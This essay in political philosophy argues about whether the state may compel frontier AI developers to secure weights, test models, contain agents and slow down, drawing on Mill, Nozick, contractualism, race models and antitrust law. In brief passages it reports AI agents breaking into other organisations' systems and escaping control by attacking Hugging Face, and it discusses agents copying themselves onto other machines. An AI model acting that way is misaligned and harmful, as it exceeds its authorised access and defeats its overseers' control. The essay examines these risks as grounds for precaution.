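In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may force people to act against their will only to prevent harm to others. He thought a "definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public was enough, so the state need not wait until somebody suffers. He contrasted this with the vaguer loss to society when someone neglects himself and becomes less useful to others, which he thought a free society could bear. He also held that the state may in principle make employers take precautions in dangerous occupations, though he thought leaving people alone was better, all else being equal.

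Mill's remarks on unenforced duties bear on Nagel's claim. A society sometimes has good reasons not to hold people responsible, such as when controlling them would do more harm than it prevents. Mill thought that a person's conscience should then take the place of the judge, and that he should judge himself "all the more rigidly" because nobody else can. On this view, a developer in a country without a security law has the same duty to protect others as a developer in a country with one, and more need to be honest with itself about whether it has met that duty.

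Nozick's support is more surprising, because he wanted the state to do so little. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974), he asked why anyone should forbid an act that might injure people, rather than allow it and make the actor pay for any injuries. One reason is that people fear some injuries even when they know they will be compensated. Another is that no payment can make up for certain injuries, and the actor may be too poor to pay for the rest. Both reasons apply to a biological attack that a stolen model helped someone plan.

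Nozick imagined a manufacturer who wants to use an efficient but very risky process in a factory near people's homes. He thought the residents could stop the manufacturer without compensating him for lost profits, but he admitted he couldn't say how much risk is too much. If stealing a penny violates someone's rights, then perhaps imposing any risk with an expected cost of a penny does too, such as a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of a million dollars' worth of damage. A rule against all such risks would forbid almost everything. Nozick noted that a society might allow mines and trains because they are valuable, even though they endanger passers-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough chambers in the gun. So a legislature can't use his approach to decide exactly how much risk to allow, though some risks are clearly too great.

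Nozick thought that some people deserve compensation for a ban. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and a ban on his driving leaves him paying for taxis while almost everyone else drives. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, those who gain security from the ban must make up for the disadvantage. He held that people may have a right to forbid an act only if they pay. This was his answer to the objection that they either have the right, and so owe nothing, or lack it and should not forbid the act.

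A developer that has to delay a release by three months to secure the model probably has no claim under this principle. Nozick measured disadvantage against a normal situation, not against what someone could have earned, and he thought a manufacturer with other profitable options suffered none. The developer can sell its older models in the meantime and the new one afterwards. A permanent ban on frontier models would do far more damage to companies that make little else. But Nozick said only that "perhaps" we should compensate a person who has no other way to earn a living, and a developer's engineers have many other ways to earn one.

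Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, called Nozick's solution to the problem of risk "radically mistaken", and Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's defence of even a minimal state fails at every step. But the case for compelling precautions rests only on the verdict about the factory, which people can accept without being libertarians.

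### If everyone imposes risks

Drivers, cooks and dog owners all put others in some danger. Barbara Fried, a legal scholar, argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many principles against harming others would rule out all action if we applied them to ordinary conduct. A developer could fairly ask why it should pay for the risks it creates when everyone else creates risks without paying.

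Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued from reciprocity that victims have a right to compensation for injuries from risks greater in degree than, and different in kind from, those they impose in return. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, but people on the ground don't endanger the pilots at all. An airline therefore owes people on the ground more than one pilot owes another.

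Fletcher used this idea to explain an English case, Rylands v. Fletcher (the shared name is a coincidence). Water from a reservoir on Rylands's land broke through an old mine shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Rylands's contractors had been careless but he had not, and the courts still made him pay. One judge relied on the fact that Rylands had brought onto his land something that would do mischief if it escaped. Fletcher pointed out that the same is true of water in a pipe. He thought it mattered more that the miners imposed no similar risk on Rylands. He also thought the result would have been different in textile country, where reservoirs were common.

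Frontier developers put one another at risk, as pilots do, and put everybody else at risk, as airlines do. If OpenAI's agents might break into Google's systems and Google's might break into OpenAI's, neither company has much of a complaint against the other. But a hospital that could lose its patient records to a stolen model poses no comparable danger to either company. A developer therefore owes the hospital no less when its rivals are careless too.

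This argument has a gap, because Fletcher was writing about who should pay after an accident, and many of his examples involve risks that the courts would have allowed to continue. To justify compulsory precautions, we also need Nozick's point that some injuries cannot be compensated. Reciprocity also excuses only normal risks, since drivers endanger one another about equally but still owe one another working brakes.

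In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2024) finds no compelling moral reason to care about reciprocity. He argues that it matters more who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. The first consideration also counts against a developer, because nobody else can protect the weights on its servers. The second is more complicated, since much of the public benefits from AI.

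### Whether benefits cancel complaints

Contractualists have the most developed account of risks that come with benefits. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it violates any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that, on this view, people may object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints can't add up to outweigh one large one. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

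Endörfer considers ten million people who live under flight paths but never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris, so we should expect about ten injuries, and the chance of at least one is over 99.9 per cent. Ex ante contractualists, such as Johann Frick, discount each person's complaint by the low probability of injury, so they allow flying. Ex post contractualists give full weight to the complaint of whoever will be hit, which seems to rule out flying. Rahul Kumar, who takes the ex ante view, would allow flying if airlines take due care and compensate anyone they injure. Endörfer agrees that the injured deserve compensation, but argues that the ex ante view can justify at most a payment discounted by how unlikely the injury was.

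Kumar's condition of due care helps answer the developer. Even people who love flying gain nothing from loose bolts on a plane. Similarly, the benefits of a new model are a reason to allow it, but not to leave it unprotected. Precaution may delay those benefits, which is a real loss to someone who needs a new medicine. That loss affects how much care the developer owes, but the developer still owes some.

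Contractualism works less well for unlikely disasters. Suppose better security would remove a one-in-500 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people in a country of 330 million. It would save two lives on average but reduce each person's risk of death by only about six in a billion. On the ex ante view, one employee who loses a bonus because the security work causes a delay might have a stronger complaint than anyone the attack might kill. The ex post view doesn't clearly do better, because Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only if somebody is almost certain to suffer it, and here there is a 99.8 per cent chance that nobody will.

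One reply is that contractualists judge principles as rules for everyone, so we should ask what would happen if every developer skipped this precaution with every model. Nozick made a related point about acts that are each too safe to worry anyone but are frightening when taken together. This reply helps, but refusing to add up small complaints still seems a poor way to think about mass death. John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law, offers a different reason to object before any harm occurs. He argues that imposing a risk can itself restrict people's autonomy by removing safe options they would otherwise have had.

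### When nobody agrees on the odds

Experts disagree widely about how likely a model is to escape human control or help kill large numbers of people. A developer might object that it can't owe precautions against a danger that may not exist. Mill's requirement that a risk be definite partly supports this objection.

Some risks are less uncertain than others. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, so developers can't dismiss that danger as speculation. If a developer doesn't know whether its new model is dangerous, taking care includes finding out, because the developer created the uncertainty and testing usually costs much less than a long delay.

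Bastian Steuwer argues in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* that we should discount people's complaints by the objective risk they face, rather than by a probability based on what someone knows. On his view, a developer's sincere belief that its model is safe wouldn't weaken anyone's complaint if the model was in fact likely to hurt them. This may be right about what developers owe, but a legislature doesn't know the objective risk either and has to rely on the evidence.

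Mill thought that when an action endangers only the person taking it, and harm is not certain, only that person can judge whether it is worth the risk. His reasoning counts against letting a developer be the only judge of a risk that falls mainly on others, especially when the developer profits from an optimistic answer. That doesn't mean the most pessimistic expert should decide, and the case for compelling an expensive precaution is weaker when the evidence for the danger is weaker.

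### What a frontier model resembles

The best comparison for misuse is a chemical supplier whose customer makes a weapon. The customer commits the crime, and a supplier with no reason to suspect him may have done nothing wrong. Mill discussed a similar problem with poisons. He thought the state could ban them if people bought them only to commit murder, but people also need them for innocent purposes. He suggested that the law might require sellers to record the buyer's name and address, the time, the quantity and the stated purpose, and sometimes require a witness. Honest buyers would lose very little, and murderers would find it harder to escape detection. He opposed requiring a medical certificate in every case, because this would make poisons expensive, and sometimes impossible, for honest people to obtain.

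By the same reasoning, a developer should at least keep track of who uses its most dangerous abilities. It may owe more than Mill's shopkeeper, because a register deters only people who fear arrest, and an arrest achieves little after an attack has killed thousands. The developer may therefore have to withhold some abilities from the general public, as OpenAI did with Astra's full hacking abilities. Honest security researchers bear part of the burden. Mill thought that limits on what people can buy infringe the buyer's liberty rather than the seller's, so the researchers have a stronger complaint than OpenAI.

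Theft is easier to judge than misuse by a customer who seemed legitimate. A developer that protects its weights poorly can't say that a customer deceived it, just as a supplier who leaves explosives in an unlocked shed can't.

When the risk is loss of control, a frontier model is more like a gene laboratory that works on dangerous viruses. The research may be valuable, but the neighbours impose no similar risk on the laboratory, and an escaped virus could spread far beyond them. The laboratory therefore owes them proper containment before it starts. OpenAI's agents escaped in something like this sense when they attacked Hugging Face. But a developer can shut down agents that run only on its own computers, whereas an escaped virus spreads without further help from the laboratory. Such agents are closer to the factory's risky process, which endangers the town but stops when the owner turns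 it off. The laboratory is the better comparison if an agent could copy itself to other people's machines.

Driving is a poor analogy for training frontier models because so few companies train them. It may become a good analogy for the everyday use of weaker agents. If most businesses run such agents, the risks will be roughly reciprocal, and ordinary care may be enough.

The argument is weakest for harm to a developer's own users. Mill thought that if someone is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, we may warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child or in no state to think clearly. So a developer owes adult users an honest warning, and more to children and people in a mental health crisis. An adult who understands that a chatbot gives unreliable medical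 advice and follows it anyway has accepted the risk.

Few users understand the risks that well, and a low rate of harm isn't much of an excuse for failing to warn them. Helmreich and Pritchard observe that when enough people use a product, even a very unlikely injury is sure to happen to somebody, and the maker can foresee it. If a chatbot has 500 million users and seriously harms one in a million, its developer should expect 500 victims.

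### Would a rival build it anyway?

A developer may say that holding back would achieve nothing because a rival would release a similar model within weeks. This replaceability objection draws on a common view that harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Nozick used the same baseline to define full compensation. On that view, if the public would face an equal danger from a rival's model, the developer hasn't made anyone worse off, and if it is more careful than the rival it displaces, it has made people safer. In either case, it can deny that it imposes a risk it needs to justify.

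Nozick noticed the difficulty but didn't resolve it. He asked whether a victim is owed something different if their position would have worsened the next day anyway. In a footnote about blackmail, he considered a victim who would otherwise have met a greedier blackmailer. The less greedy blackmailer surely still wrongs the victim, but Nozick decided that it wasn't worth the effort to state his view precisely enough to exclude the case.

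The objection that others would have caused the harm anyway excuses too much. Suppose five factories surround a town, and each releases enough poison to kill everyone in it. Each owner can truthfully say that the residents would have died even without his factory. If that excused him, five people could kill a whole town without any of them doing wrong. What others would have done may affect how much good an owner could do by stopping, but it can't settle whether he was entitled to release the poison.

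Replacement is rarely complete. If a rival is three months behind, software companies have three more months to fix weaknesses that the new model could find. If several similar models already exist, each badly protected one may give thieves another chance to steal one, as in the earlier example of five developers.

A developer can't use its claim to be the safer choice to avoid the testing, security and containment that would make the claim true. The claim is a more persuasive objection to costs large enough to push a careful developer out of the market. If Anthropic paused for a year and lost its customers to a reckless rival, the public might be in more danger than before, and could hardly insist that Anthropic owed it the pause.

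### Preventing one's own harm and helping with other people's

Mill thought the law should generally hold people responsible for harm they do, and only in exceptional cases for harm they fail to prevent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick eventually took a stricter view, writing in 2001 that society should compel only respect for negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence. Even this view seems to cover a developer's duties to secure its own weights, test its own models, contain its agents during training, and withhold a model that has already proved unreliable at staying within its limits. In each case the developer, like the airline that refuses dangerous cargo, reduces a danger it would otherwise create.

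Developers can owe these precautions to the people they put at risk even when the precautions are very expensive. In *Why Libertarianism Is Mistaken*, LaFollette notes that many American slaveholders lost their farms and fortunes when the law forced them to free the people they had enslaved, which they had always had a duty to do. A ten per cent tax to provide those people with education and health care would have restricted the slaveholders less. LaFollette is arguing against libertarians who accept costly duties not to harm people but reject less costly duties to help them. His example also shows that the cost of a precaution doesn't by itself prove that a developer was free to refuse it.

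A rough test is whether the expense would still have a purpose if the developer had never built its models. Without those models, there would be no weights to protect and no agents to contain, but the public would still need general safety research and defences against other companies' models. The duty not to endanger others therefore doesn't require the developer to pay for that research or those defences.

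Whether a developer owes a safety cost can depend on whose product creates the risk. Nozick suggested that airlines might pay to soundproof houses near an airport, because their own planes make the noise. Similarly, if a developer's new model can find weaknesses in hospital software, the developer may owe hospitals help in fixing them before release. It wouldn't owe that help merely because a rival's model could find them, although the same repair would usually protect against both. A developer also has to do enough research to know whether its own model is safe, but it doesn't have to solve the problem for the whole industry.

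Mill allowed the state to compel some kinds of help, including a "fair share in the common defence" and in other joint work that society needs. But a fair share depends partly on what others can be made to contribute, whereas a developer's duty to secure its own dangerous model does not.

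## Costs a developer refuses to carry alone while rivals do not

Developers usually cite their rivals to explain why they won't slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a letter about the automation of AI research. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes the letter as saying that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Whether this pressure excuses a developer depends on what the developer would do if its rivals slowed down, as two simple games show.

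### Would the firm wait if its rival did?

Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models. Each can spend three months securing its model or release it now. The invented numbers below give each firm's profit in billions of dollars, minus its expected losses from accidents and thefts, with A's profit first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
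| A releases | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B waits, A makes 10 by releasing and only 8 by waiting. If B releases, A makes 4 by releasing and only 1 by waiting. So A releases in either case. B reasons the same way, so both release and each makes 4. If both had waited, each would have made 8.

In the second game, a firm that releases while its rival waits gets 6 instead of 10, perhaps because some of its best engineers would resign or because its directors care about the people a stolen model could hurt.

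| Assurance game | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 8, 8 | 1, 6 |
| A releases | 6, 1 | 4, 4 |

Now A prefers to wait if B waits and to release if B releases. On these numbers, A should wait if it is more than 60 per cent sure that B will wait.

Suppose a law fines any firm that releases an unsecured model. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fine has to exceed $2 billion to stop A from taking advantage of a rival that it expects to wait. It has to exceed $3 billion before A will wait even when it expects B to release. With a fine of $2.5 billion, A will release only if it expects B to release, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

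In the assurance game, A will wait without a fine if it trusts B to wait, and a small fine reduces how much trust it needs. With a fine of $1 billion, A should wait if it is more than 40 per cent sure that B will. But here too, only a fine above $3 billion makes waiting the better choice whatever B does. These figures assume that the regulator catches everyone who breaks the rule. If it catches only half, it has to double the fine.

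The bills in Congress look rather weak by this measure. A developer that defied an order under the FRONTIER Act for three months would owe at most about $900 million for a single violation, and one that defied the AI Kill Switch Act would owe about $1.8 billion. The real gain from releasing early may be far smaller than in my tables, and a court could remove it by ordering the developer to stop. Still, a legislature that wants to change developers' behavior has to compare the penalty with what they gain by disobeying.

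Firms can truthfully say that they would lose out by waiting alone, whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm would rather continue even if its rivals waited, while in an assurance game it would rather wait if they did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies as being in the former. But Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, which amounts to a claim that it is in an assurance game.

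The difference matters morally. A firm in the assurance game releases its model early only because it fears being left behind, and a law that binds its rivals removes that reason. A firm in the prisoner's dilemma would release its model even if every rival waited. It may still want a law, because it prefers a payoff of 8 to one of 4, but it can't use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse for what it would do anyway.

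### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early and influential mathematical model of the competition argument. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level *s*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

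A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

When two teams know each other's skill, the follower can overtake a leader with advantage *d* and safety level *s* only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is then worth just under *s* − *d* to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower prefers to overtake if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader can't choose more safety than that and still win.

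If the lead is 0.2 and the teams are bitter enemies (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the teams mind losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), the chance falls to 60 per cent. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe. A developer that promises to be careful only while it is well ahead behaves much as the model predicts.

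Suppose the law bars every team in the model from choosing a safety level below 0.5. The follower can no longer cut its safety to zero, so a leader with an advantage of 0.2 can exceed the legal minimum, choosing 0.7, and still win, even if the teams are bitter enemies. The chance of disaster then falls from 80 per cent to 30 per cent.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's skill. In the later paper *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that such information can also reduce the danger. Teams race harder when they discover they are close together, but can relax when they discover they are far apart. Information was more likely to be harmful when a small lead almost guaranteed victory.

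Han, Pereira and colleagues' *To Regulate or Not* (2020) modelled a population of developers that copy whichever strategies succeed. In the model, whether the best choice for each developer conflicted with the best choice for society depended on how risky it was to skip precautions and how long the race would last. In some long races, society did better when developers took more risks, so a rule that always required precautions would have done harm.

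We can't infer from this how dangerous the actual race is, because nobody has measured how much one developer minds losing to another. The assumption that one winner takes everything also looks too strong, because several companies have sold frontier models side by side for years. A developer that falls three months behind loses customers, but it can catch up. The further that assumption is from the truth, the less a developer can use the race to excuse avoiding safety costs.

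### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The February 2026 version removed that language. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, explains the change as a response to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

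The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all its critical development work, and publish risk reports with outside review. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even users or thieves backed by a leading state couldn't use such a model to cause a catastrophe. Making that argument about theft would probably require roughly "RAND SL4", a standard of protection against very capable attackers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

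An appendix contains three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it can.
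- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The second promise is what we would expect from a firm in the assurance game. But it applies only if *all* the relevant competitors are careful, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from it. The first promise covers the case where Anthropic has no close competitor. The case that worries people most is a race among several companies, at least one of them careless, and for that case Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

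Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, which had become important by November. Version 3.1 defines a highly capable model by the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic can meet if it observes or expects AI to double the rate of progress. On 10 November, the company told prospective investors that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day earlier Anthropic had said its newest released model probably didn't meet the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR had agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the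 company's early warning threshold.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), defended it in a blog post. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, summarises his reasons. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Existing protections had taken great effort to build, and Karnofsky thought that the highest security standard was not yet achievable and that sufficient regulation looked unlikely.

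The old promise was weaker than many people believed. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version extended this to cases where any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund partly blame Anthropic for the misunderstanding, since it never corrected the impression that its promise was binding. They first viewed the new policy rather negatively but came to prefer it to a promise Anthropic would not keep.

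I find that defence fair but incomplete. A company that won't pause should say so, and a risk report that shows a high risk is more useful than a promise with an exception in a footnote. But Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did less, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. This is a loss in an assurance game, because if every developer copied the new policy, each could wait for the others to go first.

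The critics also argued that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for binding rules. The policy partly reflects this view. When Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model because others pose similar risks anyway, it must report what it did to encourage regulation, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. Three months after the criticism, Amodei called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

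### The letter and the essay

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause later rather than a pause now. Signing a request for an option requires little, so the letter is better evidence of worry inside the companies than of willingness to make sacrifices.

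Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must improve its models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of agents could do. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. He proposed starting with outside evaluators who had access like an employee's, the only step to which Anthropic committed itself. Next would come common standards and limits on the pace among companies in democratic countries, and then an agreement with other governments.

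The rivals' support was limited, and none of them offered to stop anything if the others did. Altman's pledge covered only the evaluators, the least demanding part of the plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right" but later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public.

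### Why the companies can't simply agree to wait

American competition law may forbid Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from signing a contract to slow down together, even if all three want to. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

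Even a court that weighed the benefits might refuse to count safety among them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, so defendants cannot argue that their industry is too dangerous for it. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI developers, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on third parties. But even if a company might eventually win, its lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general.

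Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, that developer and others with similar models all pause until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a joint contract, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most risk. Felstead observes that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notifications, verification and consequences for cheating, would also help a prosecutor prove an agreement.

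This suspicion of private agreements is reasonable. The first table above could also describe two firms deciding whether to keep their prices high: each gains by undercutting the other, but both do better if neither does. The law is meant to prevent that cooperation, because customers benefit from lower prices. The tables leave out the public, so they can't show whether a joint delay protects people from a dangerous model or merely lets the companies sell old ones for longer, and somebody other than the companies has to judge that.

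Competition law therefore strengthens the developers' case for compulsion. Unlike the well-coordinated rich people in Dworkin's example, developers may be unable to coordinate lawfully even if they are good at it. A state that forbids them to give one another assurance can't blame them for lacking it, and if a joint delay is important enough, the state has a reason to supply the assurance itself. Felstead notes that the competition law problem would largely disappear if a statute required developers to stop at specified thresholds, because they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

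Competition law still leaves a company free to pause alone, support a bill, let in evaluators or announce the conditions under which it would wait. It also doesn't excuse poor security, which a developer can fix without asking its rivals.

### Are developers asking to be stopped from what they could stop themselves?

In November, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) noted that Amodei had called for a slowdown while METR was still doing its assessment. People understandably find this insincere.

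A developer can speed up while calling for a general slowdown without being hypocritical, because a firm in an assurance game would slow down if its rivals did but races when they race. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma, which would race even if its rivals slowed down, also speeds up while calling for a slowdown, as does one that only wants a reputation for caution. To tell them apart, we need to see a developer make a sacrifice that a less sincere one would avoid.

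Anthropic's decision in November is better evidence than the pauses of the summer and September, which accidents prompted. The company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google, which had released four frontier models since mid-October, did not wait. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 specialists to security work.

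Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic has made a real sacrifice alone, and the accusation that it merely talks is unfair. But the company kept selling its existing models, so we can't yet tell how much the delay will cost.

The delay also weakens Anthropic's argument a little. A company that can wait six weeks while a strong rival releases model after model can't say that competition makes every solo delay impossible. Each voluntary pause makes a developer's concern for safety more believable, but also makes it harder to believe that the developer can't afford to act alone. Both can be true if the cost rises steeply with the length of the delay, which seems likely, but then the developer has to explain why it ended the delay when it did.

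Critics also suspect developers of asking for rules that would keep competitors out. A Washington Examiner op-ed, *Anthropic Armageddon*, compares Amodei's proposals to an approval process that a drug company designs and makers of generic drugs can't afford. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, complained that incumbents would write rules suited to laboratories that can afford large legal teams, and then shut others out. Most of the laws and bills described earlier partly address this worry by exempting smaller companies from their heaviest duties, though Lawfare reports that startups doubt whether such exemptions spare them. Even a law that applied only to the largest developers could favour whichever was ahead when it took effect, by making it harder for the others to catch up.

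A good safety law is still good if the developer that proposed it had a selfish motive. If a three-month delay prevents mass deaths, Congress may require it even though the company that proposed it hopes to profit. Motive matters when lawmakers rely on a developer's word, for example about how dangerous its models are or which safeguards are practical. In those cases, they should give more weight to claims that go against the developer's interests.

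A developer could prove its sincerity by promising now, in an enforceable contract, to wait under stated conditions. It could deposit a large sum with a third party and forfeit the money if embedded evaluators found that it had broken the promise. A deposit would work only for promises the developer can keep alone, because a bond posted jointly by several rivals might look like an agreement that competition law forbids. The developer could also lobby for a law that would hurt it more than its rivals, or at least not try to weaken such a law. Anthropic's record on supporting regulation is mixed. It endorsed California's SB 53, but the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* recounts that it had earlier opposed SB 1047, a more demanding Californian bill, and then offered only hedged support.

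Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for legislation to include a speed limit that would prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for research on the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work. It is therefore willing to bear alone between about a sixth and a quarter of the delay that it asks Congress to impose on everyone. A sincere firm in a competitive market might behave in roughly this way, and lawmakers can check Anthropic's sincerity by watching what it lobbies for. If Congress considered a 90-day wait and Anthropic's lobbyists argued for 14 days, the critics would have been right.

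## Duties that exist only once a public authority has set them

Suppose developers owe the public some delay before they use a new model for research on the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days and wants Congress to require 60 to 90, but perhaps developers owe no exact number of days until a law sets one. If so, a developer that waits 20 days today does nothing wrong, but it would do wrong by waiting 20 days after Congress had settled on 60. Congress could then rightly compel it to do something it had no duty to do voluntarily, much as Nagel claimed. Edmundson's drivers are in a similar position, since they have to keep left only once the law has chosen the left.

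Not everyone thinks a state needs this power. Vallentyne, in *Libertarianism and the State*, describes a state that forbids only what already violates somebody's rights and drops a case if all the victims choose not to pursue it. He thinks such a state could be just even if its citizens had no duty to obey its commands as such. This state could stop a developer from endangering a town, but it could not enforce a 60-day wait against a developer that had already taken adequate care. Defenders of the 60-day rule therefore have to explain how a legislature can add to what people owe one another.

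### Benefiting from other people's restraint

One explanation is the principle of fair play, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart formulated in 1955. He argued that when people restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from anyone who has benefited from theirs. John Rawls likewise held that we should not gain from other people's cooperation without doing our fair share. On this view, an outsider who benefits when a group follows burdensome rules has to follow them too, because it is unfair to receive the benefit without making a similar sacrifice.

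Critics mostly attack the step from receiving a benefit to owing something for it. Rawls himself came to think that people owe a return only for benefits they have voluntarily accepted. He concluded that fair play doesn't give citizens in general a duty to obey the law. Nozick imagined that 364 of your neighbours set up a public-address system and take turns broadcasting music and stories for a day each. You have enjoyed listening, but you would rather not give up a day to broadcast. Nozick thought that you don't have to, because people may not force a benefit on you and then demand something in return.

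Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, replied that Nozick's example is convincing only because nobody needs a neighbourhood broadcast. He thought people do owe a return for goods that everyone needs for an acceptable life, such as physical security, provided the scheme is worth its burdens and shares them fairly. Suppose car fumes are making it hard to breathe, and the residents agree to drive less and modify their cars. Klosko thought a driver who never agreed must still comply if enough others do. He made an exception for hopeless causes, such as the defence of the Alamo, which he thought required volunteers.

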